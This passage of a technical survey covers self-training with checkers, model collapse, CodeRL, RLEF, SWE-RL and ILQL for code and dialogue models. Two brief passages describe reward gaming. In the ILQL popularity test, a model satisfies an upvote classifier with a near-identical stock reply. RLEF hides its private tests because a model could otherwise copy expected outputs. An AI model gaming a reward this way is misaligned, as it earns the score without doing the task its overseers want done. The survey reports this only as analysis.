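| Five rounds on its correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Without the filter, the same loop made the model worse instead of better. Amin and colleagues explain that filtering brings in information from outside the model. In the puzzle loop, that information comes from the interpreter. If exactly one of 128 attempts is correct, identifying it takes seven bits of information.

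Filtering can't supply an answer the model never finds. On the MBPP training problems, filtering raised the single-attempt success rate from 22.7% to 62.6%, but the share solved within 32 attempts stayed at about 69%. This resembles the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found in RLVR. Without the filter, the share solved within 32 attempts fell to 39.6%. On GSM8K's training problems, the share solved within eight attempts fell from 62.6% to 39.3%.

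Amin and colleagues therefore added a second source of answers for the problems that the model kept failing. They proved that the loop eventually solves nearly every training problem if any nonzero fraction β of these outside answers is correct. For β = 10% and a target error of 5%, their bound is about 58 rounds with one choice of settings. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the checker never errs. In practice, the extra answers raised the GSM8K score to 44.6% but added less than a point on MBPP.

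#### When the checker is biased

Most checkers do make mistakes. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that even an imperfect one can prevent collapse, since recognizing a good example is easier than producing one. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examined what happens over many rounds. They analyzed linear regression, where a model estimates unknown parameters θ\*, and a checker accepts a generated data point only if it lies close enough to what the checker's own estimate θ_c predicts. Apart from sampling noise, the model's distance from the checker's estimate shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ in each round:

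‖θₖ − θ_c‖ ≤ ρᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖.

The model therefore ends up at the checker's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, the model starts at 7, and ρ is 0.8. After six rounds the model reaches 9.95, but further rounds carry it past 10 toward 11, so its error grows. Someone who saw only the first six rounds would expect the model to keep improving.

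Yi and colleagues also saw the early gains and the plateau in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images that a checker rated most realistic. The checker had learned from 60,000 real images. The generator came close to the quality of one trained on all 60,000, but retraining without the checker severely degraded it.

A Python interpreter checks whether a solution fits a puzzle without such bias. But it doesn't show which puzzles are worth solving, so the mix of topics can still drift. The amount of data also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when each round adds the same amount of filtered data, a model improves at first and then gets worse, while increasing the amount each round usually gives steadier gains.

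#### Keeping real data in the mix

The other main defense is to keep some of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they retained 10% of it in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. The puzzle loop does something similar by using only human-written puzzles as the prompt for new ones.

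*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when a model trained on accumulated data doesn't collapse, it can still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, because the synthetic part keeps growing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, likewise stresses that the share of real data has to stay high enough. Mixing real and synthetic data limits the damage from bad synthetic data, but only a source of new information, such as a checker, can make that data better than what the model already had.

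### Later work on checked synthetic problems

Model-written programming problems have since become a standard source of training data. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), developers had models write problems based on computer science papers and a list of 1,000 algorithms, then combine pairs of problems into harder ones. These problems are in English, so they need separate tests, and the tests can be wrong. The developers used the tests to check solutions, and checked the tests themselves by running them on solutions known to be correct.

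When no solution is known to be correct, a system can check whether several solutions agree. *rStar-Coder* (2025) discards a problem if fewer than 60% of its solutions give the same outputs, which left 380,000 problems. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common output of several solutions as the expected result of each test, then selects the solution that does best on the tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 64,000 solutions selected this way scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 47.0% when trained on unselected solutions. However, people who audited 150 of the problems found that 12.7% of the selected solutions were wrong. The puzzle format rules out this kind of error by definition, so checking is less reliable for problems written in English.

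#### When checking discards too much

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from the Codex experiment. They took 41,000 problems, each with one solution that passed its tests and one that failed, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on the passing and the failing solutions. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher. Since the problems were identical, this gain came from the solutions alone. It is far smaller than the 16.7 points in the puzzle experiment, but the models, data and measures all differ.

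Stricter checking did not always help. Requiring solutions to pass two model-written tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse because the filter removed many of the harder problems. In a separate experiment, training data with more hard problems beat data with more easy ones by 6 points, even with looser checking. Many of the rejected solutions may also have been correct. In a sample that human programmers reviewed, 49% of the solutions that failed the model-written tests passed tests written by junior experts. Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests gave the best results, but only when the tests were thorough.

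Some studies found no significant benefit from filtering. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training a small model with reasoning from stronger ones, and none of their methods for filtering answers improved the small model significantly. In *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026), which studied models that write tests, filtering made the dataset more accurate but smaller and less varied, and the trained model did not improve significantly.

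These results are compatible with the collapse experiments. A stronger teacher provides information that the student lacks and makes fewer mistakes that a filter must remove. A model trained on its own output gets new information only from the checker. Most recent coding datasets, including *X-Coder*, use stronger teachers, so their success is weak evidence that a model can improve by itself.

#### More problems or more solutions

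For a fixed amount of data, varied problems seem to matter more than varied solutions. Wu and colleagues compared three datasets of 64,000 solutions each. One solution to each of 64,000 problems worked best, followed by four solutions to each of 16,000 and then eight to each of 8,000. Expanding the number of problems from 32,000 to 200,000, with one solution each, raised the LiveCodeBench score from 43.7% to 62.7%. Judging by these results, Haluptzok and colleagues probably did not make the best use of a million examples by keeping up to eight solutions per puzzle. But drawing questions from more sources does not guarantee better data. Guha and colleagues got better results from the one or two best sources than from a mixture of eight or 16.

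The examples in the prompt also affect what a model proposes. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of 1,000 generated tasks with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a collection contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, the highest of the models they tested. A method that drew on a whole dataset of example tasks reached 29.1, while methods that expanded on a few examples stayed closer to 20.0, the score of the human-written tasks themselves.

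Yu and colleagues also found that gains fade after a few rounds. In a self-training experiment in mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round. Further rounds helped little or made it worse. The model was learning from labels it had generated, and the researchers suspect that errors in those labels had built up.

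## CodeRL: learning from unit-test results

The puzzle loop and most of its successors train only on programs that pass. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) also trained on programs that fail. They used CodeT5, a code model with 770 million parameters, and APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites. Half of the problems are for training, and each problem has about 21 unit tests. The failures mattered because even after fine-tuning on correct human-written programs, the model solved only about 2% of the test problems on its first attempt.

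### Four rewards and a baseline

CodeRL runs each program and gives it one of four rewards: −1.0 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes while running, −0.3 if it runs but fails at least one test, and +1.0 if it passes every test. A program that fails one test out of 20 gets the same −0.3 as one that fails all 20.

The update is REINFORCE with a baseline. For each problem, the model writes one program by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. The advantage is the sampled program's reward minus the greedy program's reward:

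| Sampled program | Greedy program does not compile | Greedy program crashes | Greedy program fails a test | Greedy program passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile (−1.0) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Crashes (−0.6) | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Fails a test (−0.3) | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Passes all tests (+1.0) | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

If the greedy program crashes and the sampled program runs but fails a test, the advantage is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so the update makes a wrong program more likely. This helps a model that almost never succeeds. Without the baseline, every failing program would get a negative reward, so nearly every update would make the program the model had just written less likely, even if it was the best attempt so far. The baseline lets the model learn first to write programs that compile, then programs that run, and eventually programs that pass. After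 training, fewer of the model's programs failed to compile, but more of them crashed.

A program with a higher reward isn't always closer to a correct one. A program that prints 0 for every input runs without crashing and gets −0.3, while a nearly correct program that crashes on one unusual input gets −0.6.

### A critic that weights each token

A single misplaced space can stop a Python program from running, yet the advantage applies to the whole program. Le and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller model as a critic. It reads a problem and a program and predicts which of the four outcomes the program will have. It can also make this prediction at every token, and CodeRL uses the results as weights:

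∇J ≈ (r − r_greedy) Σₜ qₜ ∇ log π(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Here r and r_greedy are the two programs' rewards, wₜ is the sampled program's t-th token, and qₜ is the probability the critic assigns at that token to the outcome that occurred.

For example, suppose a program fails a test that the greedy program passes, so its advantage is −1.3. If the critic gives "failed test" a probability of 0.3 during the opening lines and 0.8 after a faulty loop condition, the opening tokens get −0.39 and the later ones, where the failure has become recognizable, get −1.04.

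This is cruder than an ordinary value function. CodeRL's weights are probabilities, so they can shrink a penalty but can't turn it into a reward, and the good lines in a bad program still become less likely. The weighted update also no longer follows the exact gradient of the average reward. When a wrong program scores higher than one that crashes, its advantage is positive, and the update oddly reinforces most strongly the tokens where the critic assigns the highest probability to failing a test.

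### One round of training, then refining and repairing

Training has three stages:

1. As a warm start, the researchers fine-tune the model on human-written solutions for up to ten passes through the data.
2. They freeze the model, sample programs from it and run the tests. The critic learns from the results, along with the human-written solutions, which count as passing.
3. They train the model on the sum of the imitation loss and the reinforcement learning loss, with equal weight on each.

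CodeRL runs this sequence only once. It trains the critic on the warm-started model's programs and does not retrain it as the model changes, so the critic's predictions may be less accurate for later programs.

CodeRL uses feedback again when it generates solutions, without changing any weights. The model writes a batch of programs, and the system runs them on the few example tests in the problem statement. Programs that pass may still fail the hidden tests that decide the score, so the system refines them. A critic estimates, at each token, how likely the program so far is to pass. The system cuts the program where this estimate is highest, and the model writes a new ending.

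If every program fails, the critic picks the most promising one, and a separate repair model receives the problem, the faulty program and the type of error, such as a syntax error or an index out of range. The repair model has learned to turn programs sampled from the main model into correct human-written ones. The repaired programs then go through refinement. Le and colleagues allowed at most one round each of repair and refinement.

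One APPS problem is to find the greatest common divisor of the factorials of two numbers, a and b. CodeT5 without reinforcement learning wrote a program that returned the greatest common divisor of a and b themselves. The CodeRL model's program computed both factorials, which is correct but too slow for large inputs. After refinement, the program computed only the factorial of the smaller number, which is the greatest common divisor of the two factorials, and passed every hidden test.

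### Results and where they came from

On the 5,000 APPS test problems, CodeRL outperformed much larger models:

| Model | Parameters | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.06% | – | – |
| Codex | 12 billion | 0.92% | 2.25% | 7.87% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 1.12% | 1.58% | 13.76% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1.82% | 3.08% | 17.63% |
| CodeRL | 770 million | 2.69% | 6.81% | 20.98% |

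GPT-3 and Codex had not been fine-tuned on APPS, so GPT-J is the fairest comparison. Without refining and repairing, CodeRL's pass@1000 was 17.78%, barely above GPT-J's. Refining and repairing also use computation that is not included in the table, because the system writes at least one batch of programs before the 1,000 it submits.

Le and colleagues ran a separate comparison to measure what each part of the training contributed. It generated programs differently, using beam search, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

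| Training after the warm start | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| More imitation | 1.50% | 2.26% |
| Critic without the baseline | 1.36% | 1.94% |
| Baseline without the critic | 1.62% | 2.44% |
| Baseline with weights that fall steadily along the program | 1.64% | 2.58% |
| Baseline and critic | 2.20% | 3.10% |

Only the full method improved on the warm start, by 0.2 percentage points, or about ten problems out of 5,000. When either the baseline or the critic was removed, reinforcement learning made the model worse. More imitation training also made it worse, probably through overfitting, so part of the full method's benefit was that training could continue without harming the model. Better pretraining helped more than reinforcement learning. Using ten times as much Python code and adding next-token prediction raised the warm-started model's pass@1 from 1.30% to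 2.00%.

Le and colleagues also tested the model on MBPP without training it on that benchmark. It reached a pass@80 of 63.0%, compared with 61.4% for a 137-billion-parameter GPT model fine-tuned on MBPP, a difference of eight problems out of 500. The model probably didn't achieve this by copying from APPS, since only 12.6% of MBPP programs shared more than half of their lines with the APPS training data.

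### Partial credit and blame in later work

CodeRL addressed two difficulties in learning from unit tests: generated programs rarely pass, and a failure does not show which tokens caused it. Later researchers have studied both problems with stronger models.

A finer version of CodeRL's graded rewards gives partial credit for the share of tests a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this with an all-or-nothing reward on three models, in runs of 768 steps. With GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, partial credit sped up early learning but ended at almost the same pass@1, 40.9% against 40.6% for the all-or-nothing reward. Its pass@16 was lower, 55.6% against 57.6%. On Qwen3-4B, pass@1 was also lower with partial credit, 44.2% against 46.4%.

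A program that passes more tests is often no closer to a correct solution. In one problem, a program had to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with the right method and a small bug passed fewer. Partial credit for passed tests would reinforce the brute-force program and penalize the nearly correct one. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed and used a language model to sort the failures into nearly correct programs and dead ends. In 57% of the problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a nearly correct program had a negative one. The updates from a group largely canceled out, and the probability of a correct solution hardly changed.

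This does not contradict CodeRL's results, because CodeRL graded programs by type of error and trained a much weaker model. Getting from a syntax error to a running program is progress for a model that often makes syntax errors. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, point out that current models increasingly write programs that run but fail because of one subtle mistake. For such models, they argue, finding the mistake is a bigger problem than rare rewards.

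Their method locates errors without a learned critic. It runs the failing program and a known correct one on the same input, and a language model compares the recorded variables to find where the two programs first diverge. The whole advantage then goes to the tokens at that point, so if the only error in a 40-line program is on line 23, only that line is penalized. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short functions, a 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 82.1% with this method and 79.0% with plain GRPO, a difference of about five problems. The method needs a correct solution to every training problem, and it discards comparisons between programs that are structured very differently.

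Learned critics have also returned in a form that corrects CodeRL's main weakness. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train the critic alongside the model, on the same fresh programs, so that it keeps up with the model's current mistakes. The advantage of program i is

Aᵢ + α ρ Sᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the usual GRPO advantage, Sᵢ is the critic's score relative to the rest of the group, and α is a fixed weight. The factor ρ measures how well the critic's ranking of the group agrees with the test results. If they are unrelated, ρ is close to 0 and the update is ordinary GRPO. However, when every program in a group fails, the test results contain no ranking to compare with, and this check on the critic is unavailable.

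With Cao and He's method, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% across six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% with GRPO. On APPS, it scored 28.8%, compared with 25.2% with GRPO. Before any of this training, it scored 19.4% on APPS, about seven times CodeRL's pass@1, so most of the progress on APPS since 2022 has come from better starting models.

### RLEF: letting the model read its test results

CodeRL's main model receives feedback only as a number during training and is never given error messages. A separate model repairs programs. In *RLEF*, by contrast, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a single Llama 3.1 model to write a program and then try again using feedback on what went wrong.

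The model gets up to three attempts at each problem. After each one, the system runs a small set of public tests and adds the results, including any error messages, to the conversation. The conversation ends when the public tests pass or the attempts run out. The system then runs private tests on the final program as well, and the reward is +1 if it passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. A reply without valid code lowers the reward by a further 0.2. The private tests need to stay hidden because the feedback shows expected outputs, which the model could otherwise learn to copy into its next program.

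RLEF uses PPO with a value function that estimates the expected reward once, at the start of each attempt. If the estimate before the second attempt is −0.4 and the conversation ends with a reward of +1, every token in that attempt gets an advantage of 1.4, ignoring the KL penalty. This credit is coarser than in CodeRL, but the model can read the error message to work out which line to change.

The next table gives the share of programming-competition problems in the CodeContests test set that each model solved when it submitted one program after up to three attempts.

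| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before the training, these models gained little or nothing from test results. The Llama models often resubmitted the same program despite an error message. After the training, the 70-billion-parameter model solved more problems with three attempts than the 29% that AlphaCodium, a hand-built system around GPT-4, had solved by submitting five programs out of 100.

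To test whether the model was using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from an unrelated problem. The model then repaired far fewer programs. But its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten conversations fell only slightly, so some of the gain came from trying more varied programs. RLEF's advantage also shrank with a larger budget. When the 70-billion-parameter model could submit ten programs out of 100, RLEF raised its score from 50.3% to 54.5%.

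Simpler methods did worse than RLEF. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on its own successful conversations, much as STaR does, left its score at 27.2%. For the smaller model, Gehring and colleagues also tried a setup like CodeRL's, with reinforcement learning on single attempts and a separate repair model. It reached 12.6%, compared with 16.0% for RLEF. Training one model to both write and repair code therefore seems to work better than using a separate model for repair, at least on this benchmark.

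### SWE-RL: a reward without running the code

Competition programs are short and easy to run, but real software can have thousands of files and needs the right libraries and settings before its tests will start. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this problem by running no code during training. They collected millions of past code changes from GitHub and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model receives the bug report and the relevant files, reasons about the cause, and writes a patch. The reward is the similarity between its patch and the developer's, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the patch has the wrong format.

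Rewarding similarity to the correct fix brings back the weakness of imitation that tests were supposed to remove. By SWE-RL's similarity measure, the faulty Fibonacci line "if n < 3: return n" is 94% similar to the correct "if n < 2: return n". A correct fix that takes another approach may score much lower, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage such alternatives. SWE-RL still differs from imitation because the model writes its own reasoning and the reward does not depend on how it reasons.

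They also tried a stricter reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Patches vary so much that the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the model improved less. Partial credit helped here, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably because full credit was almost impossible to get.

After training with GRPO, Llama 3.3 70B fixed 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people. That was the best result at the time for a model under 100 billion parameters. The system wrote 500 patches for each issue and used tests, including some that the model wrote, to choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it fixed 33.6%. Tests were therefore still important, but for selecting patches rather than training the model.

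The effect of the training is clearer when each model gets the right files and a single attempt. The trained model fixed 34.8% of the issues under these conditions, compared with 29.6% for a version fine-tuned on synthetic examples and 5.4% for the original. Much of the gap to the original came from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original's patches had the correct format. Formatting also explains much of a widely noted improvement in mathematics, which the training did not cover. The score on MATH rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the original model scored 70.9% when Wei and colleagues also accepted answers in another format. The trained model also scored 71.6%, up from 60.5%, at working out which input gives a program's output, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself carried over.

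### Rise and collapse

Training on rewards from running code can still make a model worse at coding. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming with REINFORCE and a reward of 1 or 0. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200, although the tasks and the reward stayed the same. Lin argues that the model first became better at using skills it already had, then narrowed to a few patterns that had earned rewards and lost its more general ability to write code.

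That curve comes from a single run, but Lin found a similar pattern in ten consecutive shorter campaigns of 20 steps each. On average, about 78% of the drop from a campaign's peak to its end happened in one step, which leaves little time to react. When Lin resumed the original run from a good checkpoint, at step 50, for another 20 steps, it ended at 81%, whereas resuming from step 150 ended at zero.

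Lin's early-stopping procedure makes use of this by returning to the highest-scoring checkpoint after each campaign and limiting the next campaign to three steps more than it took to reach that peak. After ten campaigns, the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 22.2% across three runs with early stopping, compared with 11.8% across five runs without it. The model had scored 25.0% before any training, so early stopping reduced the decline but did not produce a lasting gain.

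Other remedies had mixed results. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. GRPO without early stopping finished at 20.7%, although its scores still fell by about 17 points between the peak and the end of an average campaign. GRPO with early stopping finished lower, at 17.0%, because one of three runs dropped to zero in its last campaign.

How much the models declined is uncertain. After five campaigns without safeguards, the 7-billion-parameter models averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets. The apparent decline depends heavily on which test problems are used, and each campaign used only 50 problems for training.

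A binary code reward doesn't always lead to collapse, either. Li and colleagues used one for 768 steps with the same learning rate and number of attempts per problem, and their models kept their gains. They had thousands of training problems, and both their algorithms compared each attempt with others at the same problem. Either difference could explain the better outcome, but no experiment has separated them. Lin's results are a good reason to save checkpoints and to test on problems outside the training set, but they don't show how common collapses are.

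### Code training in 2026

Reinforcement learning from unit tests is now a standard stage in training models to write code. Most of the recent systems described here use GRPO or a close variant, usually without a learned critic. Research has moved from single programs to agents that search a repository, edit files and run commands over dozens of steps, so one pass-or-fail result now covers a much longer series of decisions. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes several ways to judge the intermediate steps, including learned reward models and written rubrics. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains agents to recover after a check has rejected their patch, which extends RLEF's approach to whole repositories.

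Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, also studied how a model can learn when every attempt fails. The model compares pairs of its own failed attempts and judges which made more useful progress, for example by finding the right file. The reward rises by up to 0.15 for preferred attempts and falls by up to the same amount for the others, so no failed attempt can outscore one that passes. This resembles CodeRL's graded rewards, except that the grades depend on how the agent worked instead of how its program failed.

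After 400 training steps, the method raised Qwen3-14B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%. After 270 steps, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random bonuses of the same size did not produce these gains, so the model's judgments carried information. Some of that information may have come from the correct patch, which the model sees while it judges.

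## Implicit language Q-learning: improving from a fixed dataset

CodeRL and RLEF can easily make new attempts because a computer runs the tests. A model that learned to negotiate or to ask good questions by trial and error would need people to talk to it thousands of times. However, records of past conversations are plentiful, and someone can score them afterwards. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILQL, a method that learns from such records without making new attempts.

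ILQL uses all the attempts in the dataset, most of which may be poor, to estimate how much reward each possible next token is likely to lead to, and then steers a language model with those estimates as it writes. Imitating every attempt would only reproduce their average quality, and imitating just the best would discard what a model could learn from the rest.

### Values for single tokens

Let h be the text so far and a the next token. ILQL learns two functions. V(h) is an ordinary value function, and Q(h, a) estimates the reward still to come if the next token is a. The Bellman equation connects them:

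Q(h, a) = R(h, a) + γ V(h′).

Here R is the immediate reward and h′ is the text once the token has been added, including the other speaker's reply if the token ended a turn. The discount γ, which Snell and colleagues set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Moving Q toward the right-hand side is called a Bellman backup. In these tasks a reward arrives only at the end of a turn, and repeated backups carry it to earlier and earlier tokens.

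Q-learning sets V to the maximum of Q at h, which measures how well things could go if every later choice were the best one. The average of Q over the tokens that followed h in the data would instead measure how well things usually went.

Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews, and some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose the reward measures how positive a review is, and reviews that begin "The movie was" earn 0.6. Of those that begin "The movie wasn't", nine in ten are complaints that earn −0.2, and one in ten goes on "just good, it was a masterpiece" and earns 1.0. The average after "wasn't" is

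0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.08,

so a method that relies on averages picks "was" and gets 0.6. But the model also chooses the words after "wasn't", and it can choose the rare continuation every time. The maximum after "wasn't" is 1.0, so Q-learning finds the better path.

The averaging method, which Snell and colleagues call single-step RL, improves on the data once. It values each token by what usually followed, then picks the tokens with the highest values. In Q-learning, a better choice late in a text raises the value of the tokens that lead to it, which can change the best choice earlier. Q-learning therefore improves repeatedly through its backups, without anyone writing a new review. It can also join a good opening from a failed conversation to a good ending from another. Two conversations rarely share the same history, so this depends on the network giving similar histories similar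 values.

### A maximum over tokens in the data

GPT-2, the model in these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and most of them never follow a given text in the data. The Q values for those unseen tokens are guesses, and a maximum over the whole vocabulary would select whichever guess is most inflated. An online method would correct the error by trying that token, but an offline method can't try it, so the backups would spread the error to earlier tokens.

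ILQL therefore looks only at tokens that occur in the data, and approximates their maximum with expectile regression. This fits V with a lopsided squared error. With u = Q(h, a) − V(h), the loss is

L_τ(u) = τu² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)u² if u < 0.

At τ = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates count equally, and V settles at the average Q. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate, so V moves toward the Q-values of the best tokens. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among the tokens in the data. The maximum is implicit because the method never compares one token with another.

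In the film example, V after "wasn't" settles where the two pulls balance:

0.1τ(1 − V) = 0.9(1 − τ)(V + 0.2).

| τ | V after "The movie wasn't" | Better first word (0.6 for "was") |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.08 | was |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | was |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | was |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | wasn't |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | wasn't |

The approximation approaches the maximum rather slowly as τ rises. Snell and colleagues used values of τ between 0.6 and 0.9, and with those the method would miss the better path here. If one continuation in four were good instead of one in ten, τ = 0.9 would give 0.70 and the method would find the path. But raising τ further makes V depend on fewer examples and on any errors in their Q values.

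The lopsided loss applies only to the model's own choices. Q is trained with an ordinary squared error, which averages over things outside the model's control, such as the other speaker's reply, so a question that got a helpful answer once in ten tries, by luck, is not rated as excellent.

### Steering the language model

When ILQL writes, it combines the values with a behavior model π_b, a copy of GPT-2 that has learned to imitate the dataset:

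π(a | h) ∝ π_b(a | h) exp( β(Q(h, a) − V(h)) ).

The difference Q − V is the token's advantage, and β sets how strongly it affects the token's probability. Suppose π_b gives "was" 80% and "wasn't" 20%, and training has found their ideal values, 0.6 and 1.0 respectively. With β = 4, the probability of "wasn't" rises to 55%, and with β = 16 it rises to 99%. With β = 0, the system imitates the data.

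ILQL learns about the reward only in a second network, so the reward never changes the weights of the language model that supplies π_b. A user can adjust β without retraining. Snell and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of training the language model itself, with extra weight on high-advantage tokens. On a dialogue task where ILQL scored −5.57, the best of three settings for this approach scored −5.96 and the other two scored below −11.

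Steering also brings back the tokens that expectile regression excluded. A language model gives every token some probability, including tokens that never occur in a given context. Suppose one of these has a probability of 0.0001 and an untrained Q value that exceeds V by 1. With β = 16, the rule multiplies its probability by about 9 million before rescaling, which leaves almost no probability for the sensible tokens.

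ILQL's answer is a conservatism term, which makes the loss at each token

(R + γV(h′) − Q(h, a))² + L_τ(Q̂(h, a) − V(h)) − α log( exp Q(h, a) / Σ exp Q(h, a′) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first part fits Q and the second fits V. Q̂ is the lower of two slowly updated estimates of Q, a further guard against inflated values. The last part is the conservatism term. It has the same form as the loss for next-token prediction, with Q values in place of the model's usual scores, so it raises Q for the token in the data and lowers it for all the others. The weight α is small, between 0.0001 and 1 in the experiments.

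### Wordle and questions about pictures

The first test was Wordle, in which a player has six guesses to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The player loses one point for every wrong guess. Snell and colleagues first built a dataset that resembles the film example. A strong player supplied 9% of the games and a mediocre one 45.5%. The remaining 45.5% came from a player that copied the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them, so the best opening usually led to failure. ILQL gave the optimal guesses higher values more often than single-step RL did.

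They then used 214,930 human games from Twitter. The posts show only the colored squares, so the researchers filled in words that fit them.

In the second test, the model asked questions about a picture it could not see. It lost a point for each turn until another model could identify the picture well enough from the conversation. One variant also deducted 2 points for each reply that was exactly "yes" or "no", and a stricter variant extended this penalty to replies such as "I can't tell". The people whose conversations made up the dataset had asked many questions that drew these replies, so the data were poor examples for the variants.

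| Method | Wordle | Pictures, no penalty | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all data | −2.61 | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Fine-tuning on the best data | −2.38 | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step RL | −2.23 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −2.13 | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

With no penalty, all four methods did about equally well, because the human questions were already good. ILQL's advantage grew as the reward differed more from what the people asking the questions had been trying to do. Under the stricter penalty, ILQL lost less than half as many points as plain fine-tuning.

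A stricter filter leaves better examples but fewer of them. In Wordle, a model trained on the best 10% of games scored −2.93, worse than one trained on all of them. The −2.38 in the table came from training on the best half.

ILQL's lead over single-step RL in Wordle is less secure. The table gives each method's best setting, and ILQL had more settings to choose from. Its results ranged from −2.13 to −2.36 when it used both the values and the behavior model, while single-step RL stayed between −2.23 and −2.26. ILQL needed the behavior model in this game, because when it chose letters by Q alone, it scored −6.00, meaning that it never found the word.

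### Less toxic comments, and less varied ones

For the third test, Snell and colleagues used 4 million Reddit comments. An automatic filter scored harmless comments 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and highly toxic ones −10. ILQL achieved a perfect average of 0, compared with −0.74 for fine-tuning on harmless comments only and −3.51 for fine-tuning on all comments.

The perfect score came at β = 32, where the model had little left to say. Its entropy was 2 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about seven comments. Lower settings of β make a fairer comparison:

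| Method | Average score | Entropy (nats) | Toxic in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all comments | −3.51 | 138 | 43 of 159 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless comments | −0.74 | 81 | 12 of 158 |
| ILQL, β = 4 | −0.47 | 151 | 4 of 164 |
| ILQL, β = 8 | −0.12 | 79 | – |
| ILQL, β = 32 | 0.00 | 2 | 0 of 164 |

At β = 4, ILQL produced less toxic and more varied comments than the model trained on harmless comments. Single-step RL did about as well as ILQL at a similar entropy, which is understandable, since writing a single comment requires little planning.

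Filtering probably fails here because it removes the examples of what to avoid. Many comments near the border between harmless and toxic pass the filter by chance, and a model trained on them sometimes writes toxic ones. Snell and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly relabeling each moderately toxic comment as harmless or highly toxic. The score of the model trained on filtered data fell from −0.74 to −1.61, while ILQL's stayed at 0.

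The results for popularity are much weaker. In this version, a comment earned 10 points if a classifier predicted more upvotes than downvotes. ILQL averaged 9.83 and filtered fine-tuning 7.06, but ILQL's entropy was only 0.18 nats, so it gave nearly the same safe, stock reply every time. That satisfied the classifier without making ILQL a better commenter. At β = 1, it scored 6.29 with an entropy of 39, below the filtered model on both measures.

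### Why token-level Q-learning did not become standard

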